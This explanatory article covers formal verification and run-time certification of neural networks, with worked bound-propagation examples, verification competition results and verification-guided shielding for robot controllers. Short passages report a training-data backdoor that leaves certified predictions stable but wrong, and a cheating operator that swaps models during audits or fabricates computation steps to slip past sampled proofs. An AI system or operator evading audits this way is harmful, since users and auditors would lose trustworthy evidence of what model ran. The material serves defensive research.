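# Offline verification and per-inference certification of neural networks

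## What a guarantee about a neural network says, and when it can be obtained

Formal verification of a neural network uses mathematical proof, rather than trial runs, to establish that the network's outputs obey a stated rule. In offline verification, engineers look for a proof that covers every input in a stated range before the network goes into service. In per-inference certification, the running system computes a guarantee, called an online certificate, for the one output it is about to use. Both methods address a weakness of testing, which covers only the inputs someone tried. A network that handles those well can still fail on an input almost identical to one of them. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green once a single pixel changes.

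For the purposes of proof, a network is a function that takes a list of numbers (pixels, sensor readings, encoded words) and returns another list of numbers. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to every entry, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. This is very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training sets the weights. After that the function no longer changes, and anyone who has the network's file can write it out in full. Proofs are difficult because there are so many cases to consider. Each ReLU outputs either its input or zero, so a network with 32 of them has up to 2<sup>32</sup> (about four billion) on-off patterns, each with its own linear formula.

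Networks of that size already steer robots. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi et al., 2022) describes networks with 32 ReLUs trained to drive a Turtlebot 3, a small research robot, towards a target. Each network has nine inputs: seven laser range readings, spaced 30 degrees apart and reaching one metre, plus the direction and distance of the target. Its three outputs score the actions forward, left and right. Suppose the controller carries out the highest-scoring action. That step is a decision point, a place where a system acts on a network's output or passes it on as fact. A large system may contain many networks but only a few decision points, and the harm from a missing guarantee occurs at those points.

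### Writing the rule down

Suppose the robot must not drive forward when its front range sensor reads under 30 cm. Before anyone can prove this, someone has to turn it into a specification, a precise statement of which outputs the network may give for which inputs. A specification has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, and the claim is that every input that meets the precondition yields an output that meets the postcondition. For the robot:

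$$x_{\text{front}} < 0.30 \;\Longrightarrow\; y_{\text{forward}} < \max(y_{\text{left}},\, y_{\text{right}})$$

for every value of the other eight inputs within their ranges. That last clause does most of the work. It takes in the target sitting right behind the obstacle, walls on both sides, and combinations of readings that nobody would think to stage in a test.

A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, searches for an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the specification. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Amir and colleagues ran such queries on 780 steering networks, all of which had reached at least 96% success in training. The queries covered only situations in which the robot had a free direction to turn to. The verifier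 found that 752 of the networks would drive the robot into an obstacle in at least one such situation, and it usually needed only seconds per query.

Even a rule this short can leave details unstated, such as what type of number each input and output is. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard language for specifications that requires this type to be declared, among other things. The type matters because networks run on floating-point numbers, which are rounded, while solvers often use exact real numbers. A proof about the exact function can fail for the rounded one when an output is very close to the limit of what the rule permits.

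### Sound, complete and locally robust

A checker is sound if it never approves something that violates the specification. Soundness lets us trust an approval, but it isn't enough to make a checker useful, since a program that rejects everything is sound. A checker is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete checker can also answer "unknown", which is not evidence of danger, because the tool may have estimated the range of the network's outputs too loosely to decide. Completeness takes a lot of computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance, and practical complete tools divide the problem into cases using branch and bound.

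The scoring rules of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, suggest that researchers weigh soundness much more heavily than completeness. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each task consists of a specification, a network and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, while answering "unknown" or running out of time earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct answers earn.

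The robot's rule is easy to write because its inputs have meanings. Pixels do not, and nobody can state as a precondition which of all possible images show a stop sign. Researchers therefore fell back on a property they can state for any classifier. A network is locally robust at an input $x$, for a distance $\varepsilon$, if no input within that distance changes the prediction:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

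where $f$ returns the predicted class. A distance for which someone has proved this is a certified radius of $x$. On the robot, with a front reading of 45 cm and a sensor error of up to 2 cm, the property would be that the network picks the same action for every front reading from 43 to 47 cm, the other inputs staying as they are.

### Three times to obtain the guarantee

Offline, the verifier checks the 30 cm rule over the whole input range at once, with the front reading anywhere from 0 to 30 cm and the other eight inputs anywhere in their ranges. If it returns a proof, the rule holds for every reading the robot could get, and the robot needs no further check for this rule as long as the network stays the same. If it returns a counterexample, the engineers have useful information but no guarantee, and they must retrain the network or restrain it some other way.

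When the verifier cannot prove a rule over the whole range of inputs, semi-offline analysis can still use proofs that cover part of it. The engineers cut the range into many smaller boxes and run the verifier on each one. It might prove the rule wherever both sides are clear, but fail where there is a wall on the left and the target is straight ahead. The engineers store the boxes that passed as certified regions, and the robot checks whether its current reading falls in one. If it does, the robot acts on the network's output directly; otherwise it uses a fallback, such as braking. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated agent that avoids obstacles in a two-dimensional arena. Their fallback was a shield, a run-time component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The formal proofs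 took about two hours per network and had to be done only once. Afterwards, the agent had to call the shield on 29% to 45% of its steps instead of all of them.

An online certificate covers only one step. For example, if the front sensor reads 27 cm and the network proposes moving forward, a check compares the reading with the rule and blocks the move. For a rule this simple, the check is a single line of code and requires no analysis of the network. Analyzing the network is still useful for two reasons. A robot whose network keeps proposing forbidden moves will be stopped repeatedly, and most rules need more than one comparison, which adds computing time. Corsi and colleagues gave their shield 1,000 logical formulas to enforce, and calling it at every step multiplied the computing time of a run by 31 to 40.

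### Four meanings of "certificate"

People use the word for at least four run-time guarantees, and a system can have any one of them while lacking the rest.

A stability certificate establishes that the current prediction is locally robust. A certificate of safe action applies to the robot's next step. At 27 cm, for example, moving forward fails the check and turning passes. The safe-action certificate depends on a written rule and, for all but the simplest rules, on a model of how the surroundings will respond. Corsi and colleagues add that the action a shield substitutes is safe under the rule but may not be the best safe action.

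An independent check examines the output itself, regardless of how it was produced. Counterexamples are the clearest case. When a tool in VNN-COMP reports a violation, the organisers run the submitted input through the network in a fixed software environment and accept the violation only if the run confirms it. A report of "no violation" comes with no comparable evidence, so the organisers catch a mistaken one only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Mathematical proofs can also be checked independently. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite the main theorems of a cryptographic paper in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The result was strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions. Human readers must still judge whether those assumptions are right, and Dalal does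 not consider the exercise a substitute for peer review.

A certificate of origin shows that a particular network computed a given output from a given input. It matters when the network runs on someone else's machines, because an offline proof about one set of weights doesn't apply if the operator has swapped in another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a provider who serves users a biased model and substitutes an unbiased one during audits. In the cryptographic version, the operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that identifies the weights, and then attaches to each output a proof that those weights produced it.

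*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, judged in September that this overhead was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable for frontier models. That judgment already needs qualifying for mid-sized models, because in November Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved whole replies from models of 30 to 33 billion parameters. Proving the replies took 41 to 50 times as long as computing them and cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). The proofs cover a copy of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic, which chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in Solberg's main accuracy test.

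| Certificate | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stable prediction | No input within the certified radius changes this prediction | Whether the prediction is right; what larger or different changes would do |
| Safe action | This action obeys the written rule, given the sensor readings and the model of the surroundings | Whether the rule covers every danger; whether the readings are true; whether the action is any use |
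| Independent check | This output meets the checker's criterion, whatever produced it | Whether the criterion captures what the user wanted |
| Origin | This network computed this output from this input | Whether the output is true, safe or stable |

A stability certificate does not show that a network's answer is right. Readers may think it does partly because some definitions of local robustness include correctness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, for example, require every nearby input to receive the true label. An evaluator with a labelled test set can use that definition, but a running system has no true label to compare with, so an online certificate can cover only the weaker property that nearby inputs all get the same prediction. Brau and colleagues note that if the model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees that it remains confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

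Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) show in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that a network's predictions can be stable but mostly wrong. They added 1% extra images to the training data of networks that read handwritten digits. Each extra image had a small white square in one corner and a random label. On test images with the square, the networks trained for provable robustness averaged 8.8% accuracy, about the same as random guessing. The certifier still certified 93.6% of the predictions at the largest perturbation size.

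### What the probability is over

A deterministic guarantee, such as a sound verifier's proof, has no exceptions if its assumptions hold. Other guarantees hold with a stated probability, which means little unless the reader knows what is random.

The randomness behind a probabilistic guarantee may come from the certifier's own sampling. Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier by adding random noise to many copies of an input, classifying each copy and taking a majority vote. The input stays fixed, and the chance of a false certificate comes from an unlucky set of noise samples. Higher confidence requires more computation. Corsi and colleagues also used sampling, to estimate which regions are safe by testing points inside them. In the two-dimensional arena, a formal verifier then confirmed those regions. For a second task, robot navigation, the team skipped formal verification to save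 time, so the regions it treated as safe carry only a probabilistic guarantee.

The probability may instead be over inputs. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a certifier can certify at a given radius. A value of 95% means that one test input in twenty is misclassified or cannot be certified, but it cannot be used to tell whether this is true of the current input. Lorenz and colleagues use the term "offline certification" for measuring the certifiable share of a test set in advance, which is much weaker than offline verification of a whole range. The measured share holds only while the inputs in service resemble the test set, and their white square was enough to make the inputs differ from it.

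With certificates of origin, the randomness usually comes from the verifier, which issues unpredictable challenges that a cheating operator could pass only by luck. Solberg puts the error at a negligible 2<sup>−103</sup> for each round of the exchange. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, accept a far larger error in return for a proof that takes less computation. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, into 163 chunks and proved five: the two that touch the prompt and the answer, and three drawn at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the draw includes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. Strengthening the proof of each chunk does not raise this probability. Repeating the audit raises the chance of detection slowly, to about half after 37 independent audits of the same corruption and to 95% after 160. These figures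 assume that the operator cannot predict the draw. If the draw depends only on data the operator supplies, a cheating operator can keep altering a fabricated step until the sample misses it, and on the much smaller GPT-2 each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds.

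## Proving a property before deployment, and why the strongest guarantees come from there

A range of inputs contains far too many points to run through a network one at a time, so a verifier calculates with the whole range at once. Bound propagation starts from the smallest and largest value of each input and derives limits on every neuron's value, layer by layer. If the limits on the outputs satisfy the postcondition, the calculation is a proof for the entire range. If they don't, the verifier can split the range into pieces and bound each one separately, which is the idea of branch and bound. In *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, Manino (2026) also includes handing part of the problem to an optimisation solver, and describes existing tools as combinations of these techniques.

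### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The property to prove is $y \le 1.2$. A person can see that it holds, because the network computes the absolute value of $x$, so $y$ never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove it from the weights, using a procedure that also works when nobody can see what function the network computes.

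The simplest version of bound propagation uses intervals. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ both lie between 0 and 1. Their sum $y$ then lies between 0 and 2, and because 2 is more than 1.2, the result is "unknown". The upper bound of 2 is sound, but no input comes near it, because the first neuron outputs 1 only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = -1$. Interval arithmetic keeps two numbers per neuron and ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. In a deep network, this loss of information accumulates from layer to layer.

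Splitting the input range at 0 fixes this. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first neuron still lies between 0 and 1, but $-x$ is never positive, so the second neuron is exactly 0 and $y$ is at most 1. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first neuron is 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range and both satisfy $y \le 1.2$, so the property is proved.

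Linear bounds get there without a split. Instead of two constants, the verifier keeps straight lines in $x$ above and below each neuron. If a ReLU's input $z$ ranges from $l$ to $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, its output lies below the line that joins the two ends of the curve:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, this gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le (1-x)/2$. In the sum the $x$ cancels:

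$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

Any line $az$ with a slope $a$ from 0 to 1 stays below the curve, so a verifier can choose which one to use as the lower bound. The choice affects the lower limit on $y$. Slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second give $y \ge x$, which allows values down to −1. Equal slopes cancel again and give $y \ge 0$, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

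Bounding each neuron with lines does not always give an exact limit. The network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ always outputs 0, but with one line above the first neuron and one below the second, the best upper limit is 0.5. Splitting the input range at 0 makes the limit exact, because both neurons output $x$ in one half and 0 in the other. If a property is false, no bound can prove it. For the absolute-value network and the property $y \le 0.9$, running the network at $x = 1$ settles the question, because the output of 1 disproves the property.

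### Why the cases multiply

On a larger network, branch and bound repeats a few steps:

1. Search for a counterexample, usually by starting from some input and changing it step by step in whichever direction brings the outputs closer to a violation.
2. If the search finds nothing, compute bounds. If they satisfy the property, close the case.
3. If the bounds are too loose, split the case in two. Either halve the range of one input, or pick a neuron that could still be on or off and treat the two possibilities separately.
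4. Do the same with each new case until none is left, a counterexample turns up, or time runs out.

Halving input ranges works well when there are few inputs. On an image, halving the range of one pixel changes almost nothing, so tools split neurons instead. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research centre CEA, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

Once a ReLU is fixed as on or off, its bounding lines match it exactly. When every neuron is fixed, the verifier can settle the case exactly, which makes the method complete. But the method can take a long time to run, because each additional undecided neuron can double the number of on-off patterns. With 300 undecided neurons, there are up to about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> patterns.

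Verifiers rarely have to check nearly that many cases. In the absolute-value network, two neurons have four conceivable combinations, but $x$ cannot be positive and negative at once, so one split settled both. In a real network, the first round of bounds often shows that a neuron is stable, meaning it is on, or off, across the whole range and needs no split. Good bounds also settle a case early, so the verifier does not have to subdivide it further. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, ReluSplitter, whose makers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network is written, and two networks with identical behaviour can take very different amounts of work to verify.

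Even a cleverer method almost certainly couldn't avoid the doubling for every network, because verification is NP-complete. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit this result to Katz and colleagues (2017) and Sälzer and Lange (2021). A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, here by running the network on the proposed counterexample. But a method that always found solutions quickly for one such problem could be adapted to do so for all of them, and decades of work on the others have produced no such method.

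Verification problems can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses of the form "a or b or c". A single neuron can test a clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$ outputs 1 when all three are false and 0 otherwise. Manino's VNN-COMP benchmark, SAT ReLU, uses this kind of translation to turn 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly determine whether any formula has a solution.

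NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a given network may still be easy to verify. In 2025, three of the seven tools solved all 100 of Manino's instances within the time limit. Still, nobody can promise an engineer a solving time in advance. A single input is enough to disprove a property, but proving it may require accounting for an enormous number of cases.

### From days to two minutes

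The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The lowest of its five outputs determines the advisory. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, which makes 186 queries.

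These queries took anywhere from seconds to days when researchers first ran them, and some never finished. VNN-COMP 2025 allowed 116 seconds for each so that the whole set would fit into six hours. Three tools answered all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47, and three tools again answered them all in 2026. The counterexamples matter as much as the speed, because each is a concrete encounter in which a network breaks the rule.

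SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that one of the organisers entered in 2026, indicates how much of this depends on splitting. It searches for counterexamples and computes tuned linear bounds but never splits, and it answered 92 of the 186.

The competition as a whole covers many kinds of network. A tool can earn up to 100 points on each benchmark, scored relative to the best tool on that benchmark, so a perfect total was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. The table gives scores on the main tracks for all seven tools from 2025 and two tools that were new in 2026.

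| Tool | Score 2025 | Solved 2025 (of 2,699) | Score 2026 | Solved 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 1,551 |
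| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |

SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, so its "no violation" answers are not proofs. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It finished within 3% of the winner, and the organisers penalised none of its answers.

α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the queries in 2025, but this percentage flatters the field, because 1,080 of the 2,699 concerned sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters (a network's adjustable numbers). A breakdown by size is more informative, though it holds a surprise.

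| Benchmark | Task of the network | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilise a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft to turn | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Classify small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| CORA | Classify digits and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 153 of 180 |
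| CIFAR-100 | Classify small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Classify photographs | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The largest network has a perfect record, and one of the smaller ones has the worst. This is partly because the ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet query sets exclude queries that simple bounds could already prove, so the percentages in those rows cover only the harder queries. The width of the input range also matters at least as much as the size of the network. Some VGG-16 queries let only a single pixel vary in an input of 150,528 values, which leaves most neurons stable and few unstable ones to split.

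In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, up from 129. This looks like progress, but the size of the gain is uncertain because Ladner and colleagues still list benchmarks designed for year-to-year comparison among their ideas for the future.

### When the network steers something

All of these queries evaluate the network once, but a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next reading. To prove a property of the network and the physical system together, a tool starts from a set of possible states (positions, speeds, angles) and bounds the network's commands over that set. It then uses the equations of motion to bound the states one control period later, and repeats this until the end of the time span. The result is a tube that contains every possible trajectory. Each step makes the bounds somewhat looser, and this looseness carries into the next step, so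 the tube can grow until it touches a forbidden region that no real trajectory would reach.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four tools on twelve such systems. The table shows a selection.

| System | Control period | What the tools had to prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.1 s | Safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | All four tools, 0.1 to 3.2 s |
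| Quadrotor | 0.1 s | Settles at the right height within 5 s | CORA 33 s; CROWN-Reach 3,466 s |
| Robot, ordinary training | 0.2 s | Avoids an obstacle, is at its goal after 6 s | CROWN-Reach 135 s; CORA 412 s |
| Robot, robust training | 0.2 s | The same | All four tools, 2.3 to 33 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.02 s | Pole upright and still from 8 to 10 s | CORA 227 s, from a reduced set of starts |
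| Spacecraft docking | 1 s | Obeys a speed limit for 40 s | No tool |

The proof for the cart covers only 2.6% of the original volume of starting states, because CORA shrank the range to 40% in each of four dimensions. The report attributes the difficulty to the short control period, since more steps per second add more slack to the computed bounds. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 boxes and prove the property for each one.

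These proofs also depend on assumptions that a one-shot query doesn't need. The tool immrax treats controllers as if they reacted continuously instead of once per control period. With this assumption, it found that a pendulum controller violates its specification, while the other three tools, which modelled the periodic updates, proved that the controller meets it. In a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, the aircraft stay a safe distance from each other for two of the four starting descent rates if the pilot picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but for only one of those two if the pilot picks the worst. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, and the list of solved systems has hardly changed since 2025.

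### What an offline proof has over a certificate for one input

The first argument for offline proofs is how much they cover. A proof that a rule holds for every input in a range covers all of their neighbourhoods, whereas a per-inference certificate covers only one. Suppose an online check on an ACAS Xu network certified every reading that differs from the current one by at most 1% of each input's full range. Each certificate would cover a box 2% wide in each of five dimensions, and it would take 50<sup>5</sup>, or about 312 million, such boxes to fill the range. A single offline proof covers the whole range, including encounters that nobody thought to test.

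Time is also a constraint, because many controllers must produce a command every 10 to 100 milliseconds. The 116 seconds that VNN-COMP allows for an ACAS Xu query would span 1,160 to 11,600 such control periods. CORA's proof for the quadrotor took 334 of the quadrotor's control periods, and CROWN-Reach's took almost 35,000. But the tools needed at most 0.4 seconds for each case of the climb-or-descend system, which issues advice once a second. Checking one reading is a smaller task than proving a property for a whole set of starting states. A program that stayed loaded would also avoid much of the competition tools' start-up time, which was 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in 2026.

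The unpredictability of solving times is a bigger obstacle to run-time verification than their average length. The two robot controllers in the table have the same architecture and task, but CORA took 2.3 seconds on one and 412 seconds on the other. A running controller has to act when its control period ends, whether or not the verifier has finished, so the value of a complete verifier at run time depends on what it can prove in the time available. Offline, a hard query can run overnight on a large machine.

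Engineers can also fix a failure they find before deployment. A counterexample gives them a specific input that violates the property. They can then add similar inputs to the training data, narrow the range in which the network may operate, or add a rule that overrides it. If a certificate fails at run time, the system can brake, abstain or hand over to something simpler, but the network stays the same. Some tools also use a verifier during training. The toolset behind the VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve, for example, includes a verification-guided stage for networks meant to certify the safety of a control system across its whole state space.

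Engineers can even train a network so that it becomes easier to prove things about. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos compare several methods of such certified training, among them one called MTL-IBP. For each training example it combines two estimates of how badly the network could do within the permitted perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

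$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss at the worst input an attack could find, which may be lower than the true worst-case loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ is the loss implied by interval bounds, which is at least as large as the true worst case and often much larger. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ pushes the network towards weights for which even crude interval bounds are useful. Surprisingly, training on these loose bounds works better than training on tighter ones. It reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the weight $\alpha$ controls this trade-off. The robust robot controller in the table was trained with a related method that uses sets of states instead of single states, which cut CORA's proof time by a factor of about 180.

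Outsiders can also review an offline proof. The network file and the specification don't change, so a regulator or a rival team can run a different verifier on the same query. VNN-COMP does this on a large scale and has exposed many bugs in verifiers. A claim that a property holds is still harder to check than a claim that it fails, because no single input can prove it. Researchers have started to make verifiers write out their reasoning in a form that a separate program can check, but the organisers of VNN-COMP still describe requiring this as a long-term goal. For now, reviewers can rerun the proof and read the specification. Reading the specification takes longer than any control loop allows, but it may be the more valuable check, since even a flawless proof protects nobody if the specification is wrong.

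### Where the argument stops

This argument doesn't apply to much of what is called offline certification, because it covers a test set rather than a range of inputs. For example, VNN-COMP 2026 included six image classifiers produced by certified training, and α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best network classified 83.5% of images correctly. For 66.0% of images, the tool could prove that no change of up to 2 brightness steps (out of 255) per pixel would alter the correct answer. When changes of up to 8 steps were allowed, the best figures were 57.7% classified correctly and 35.5% proved.

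With 10,000 test images, the 66.0% figure has a sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points either way. But no certified robust accuracy can establish whether the network is robust on the next image. For that image, a certificate computed on the spot is a stronger guarantee than any statistic. Verification before deployment therefore gives the strongest guarantee only when it proves the property over a range of inputs, which is stronger than certifying one input.

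Even measuring the percentage takes a lot of computing. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, and those queries alone used almost 35 days of computing. For one network, 14.3% of the images remained undecided, so its true robust share is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

A second limit is that someone has to write down the input range. For ACAS Xu this takes five pairs of numbers, each with a physical meaning. Nobody can do the same for "all street images". The set of all possible pixel values is easy to state, but nearly everything in it is noise, and no sensible rule about pedestrians applies to noise. That leaves local robustness around known images, and the neighbourhoods can be very small. In the VNN-COMP benchmark MetaRoom, which concerns cameras on indoor robots, the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. For slightly more demanding properties, verifiers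 tend to find counterexamples instead of proofs. On a benchmark of road-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 queries in 2025 and found a violation in all 43.

Engineers can recover some of the range by training a second network, a generator, to draw images from a few meaningful numbers, and then verifying the two networks as one. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 properties and found a counterexample to the other. Each proof holds over a range of inputs, but only for images the generator can draw, so it would not cover a wet taxiway at dusk if the generator never learned to draw one.

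Ranges can also be too wide. safeNLP represents each sentence and its rewordings as points in a 30-dimensional space and uses the smallest box around them as the range. The networks misclassify some point in 647 of the 1,080 boxes, but the verifier's result doesn't show whether any of those points corresponds to an actual sentence.

Offline verification can handle some large networks, but the proofs with the broadest coverage come from small ones. Manino can point to models with more than 100 million parameters, and the VGG-16 results support this. However, the VGG-16 proofs cover only perturbations of individual images. Proofs that cover everything a network could encounter exist for networks like ACAS Xu, with 300 neurons and five inputs, and the steering networks of Amir and colleagues, with 32 neurons and nine inputs. Networks that process camera images are far larger, and language models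 are larger again by several orders of magnitude.

In a car or a robot, engineers can usually verify the small network that chooses the action but not the large one that interprets the camera image. A proof about the small network doesn't establish that its inputs are accurate. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the car can hit them even though the small network meets its specification.

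## Reusing offline proofs as cheap runtime checks

When a proof over the whole input range fails, engineers can still store the regions where it succeeds as certified, so that the running system needs its computationally heavy check only outside them. Corsi and colleagues introduced this method, called verification-guided shielding, because training alone did not give them a network they could prove safe. They trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks, and none of the hundreds they analysed was safe over the whole input range. In the simulated arena, the five best policies reached the target in 91% to 97% of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier still found inputs for which each of the five would hit a wall.

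A hundred trials without a collision are weak evidence for the shield. In a separate comparison, the same five policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield. If those are rates per run, an unshielded policy has a 54% to 81% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

### From a failed proof to a stored region

For the arena, the procedure went as follows:

1. Cut the input range into boxes. A program called ε-ProVe tests random points in each box. If none of them breaks the rule, it marks the box as probably safe. Otherwise it cuts the box again or gives up on it. This took four to eight minutes per policy.
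2. Prove the boxes that passed. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, searches each one for a counterexample, and any box that contains one joins the unsafe boxes. This took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors.
3. Shorten the list. There were about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, and searching them all at every step would be slow, so the team merged groups of them into larger ones.
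4. At run time, look up the current input. Inside an unsafe box, the agent calls the shield. Everywhere else it acts on the network's output directly.

Mistakes in cutting and merging don't compromise safety, because the agent may trust only boxes that Marabou has proved safe. Merging can cause some safe inputs to be treated as unsafe, which leads to a few unnecessary shield calls. If ε-ProVe wrongly passes a box, Marabou still has to verify it.

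The sampling comes first because finding every safe region is a much harder problem than finding one counterexample, and a few thousand random points quickly rule out most of the bad boxes. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, worked out how far engineers can trust the sampling by itself. Suppose ε-ProVe accepts $m$ boxes after testing $n$ points in each, and we want at least a share $R$ of every accepted box to be safe. A box that falls short of this passes with a probability of at most $R^n$, so the confidence that none of them falls short is

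$$\alpha = (1 - R^{\,n})^m$$

With $R$ = 99.5% and 3,500 points, a bad box is accepted about once in 42 million attempts, and the confidence for 4,000 boxes is 99.99%. Up to 0.5% of the accepted volume may still break the rule, and no finite number of samples can reduce that limit to zero. Corsi and colleagues stored regions for robot navigation without formal proofs, so those regions have only this kind of statistical guarantee.

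### What the lookup costs

Selective shielding reduced the slowdown from 31–40 times to 13–22 times in the arena, and from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times in the robot task. The baseline is a small network that decides very quickly, so the delay in milliseconds may be acceptable even when the slowdown factor is large.

If running the network takes one unit of time, a step with selective shielding takes roughly

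$$1 + \ell + p\,c$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of the lookup, $c$ the cost of calling the shield, and $p$ the share of steps on which the agent has to call it. Three of the robot policies called the shield on only 1.3% to 3.4% of their steps, but their runs still took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. Shield calls explain at most 0.12 of that increase. The lookup therefore probably cost about half as much as running the network, although differences in the length of the runs may account for some of it.

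Storing regions saves time only if $\ell$ is less than $(1-p)\,c$. The arena's shield easily meets this condition. The rule against driving forward within 30 cm of an obstacle does not, because checking it takes a single comparison, which is faster than any lookup.

The share $p$ varies a lot between similar networks. The five robot policies differed only in their random starting weights, but they needed the shield on between 1.3% and 61.7% of steps. A team that has trained several candidates can run the offline analysis on all of them and deploy the one that needs its shield least often.

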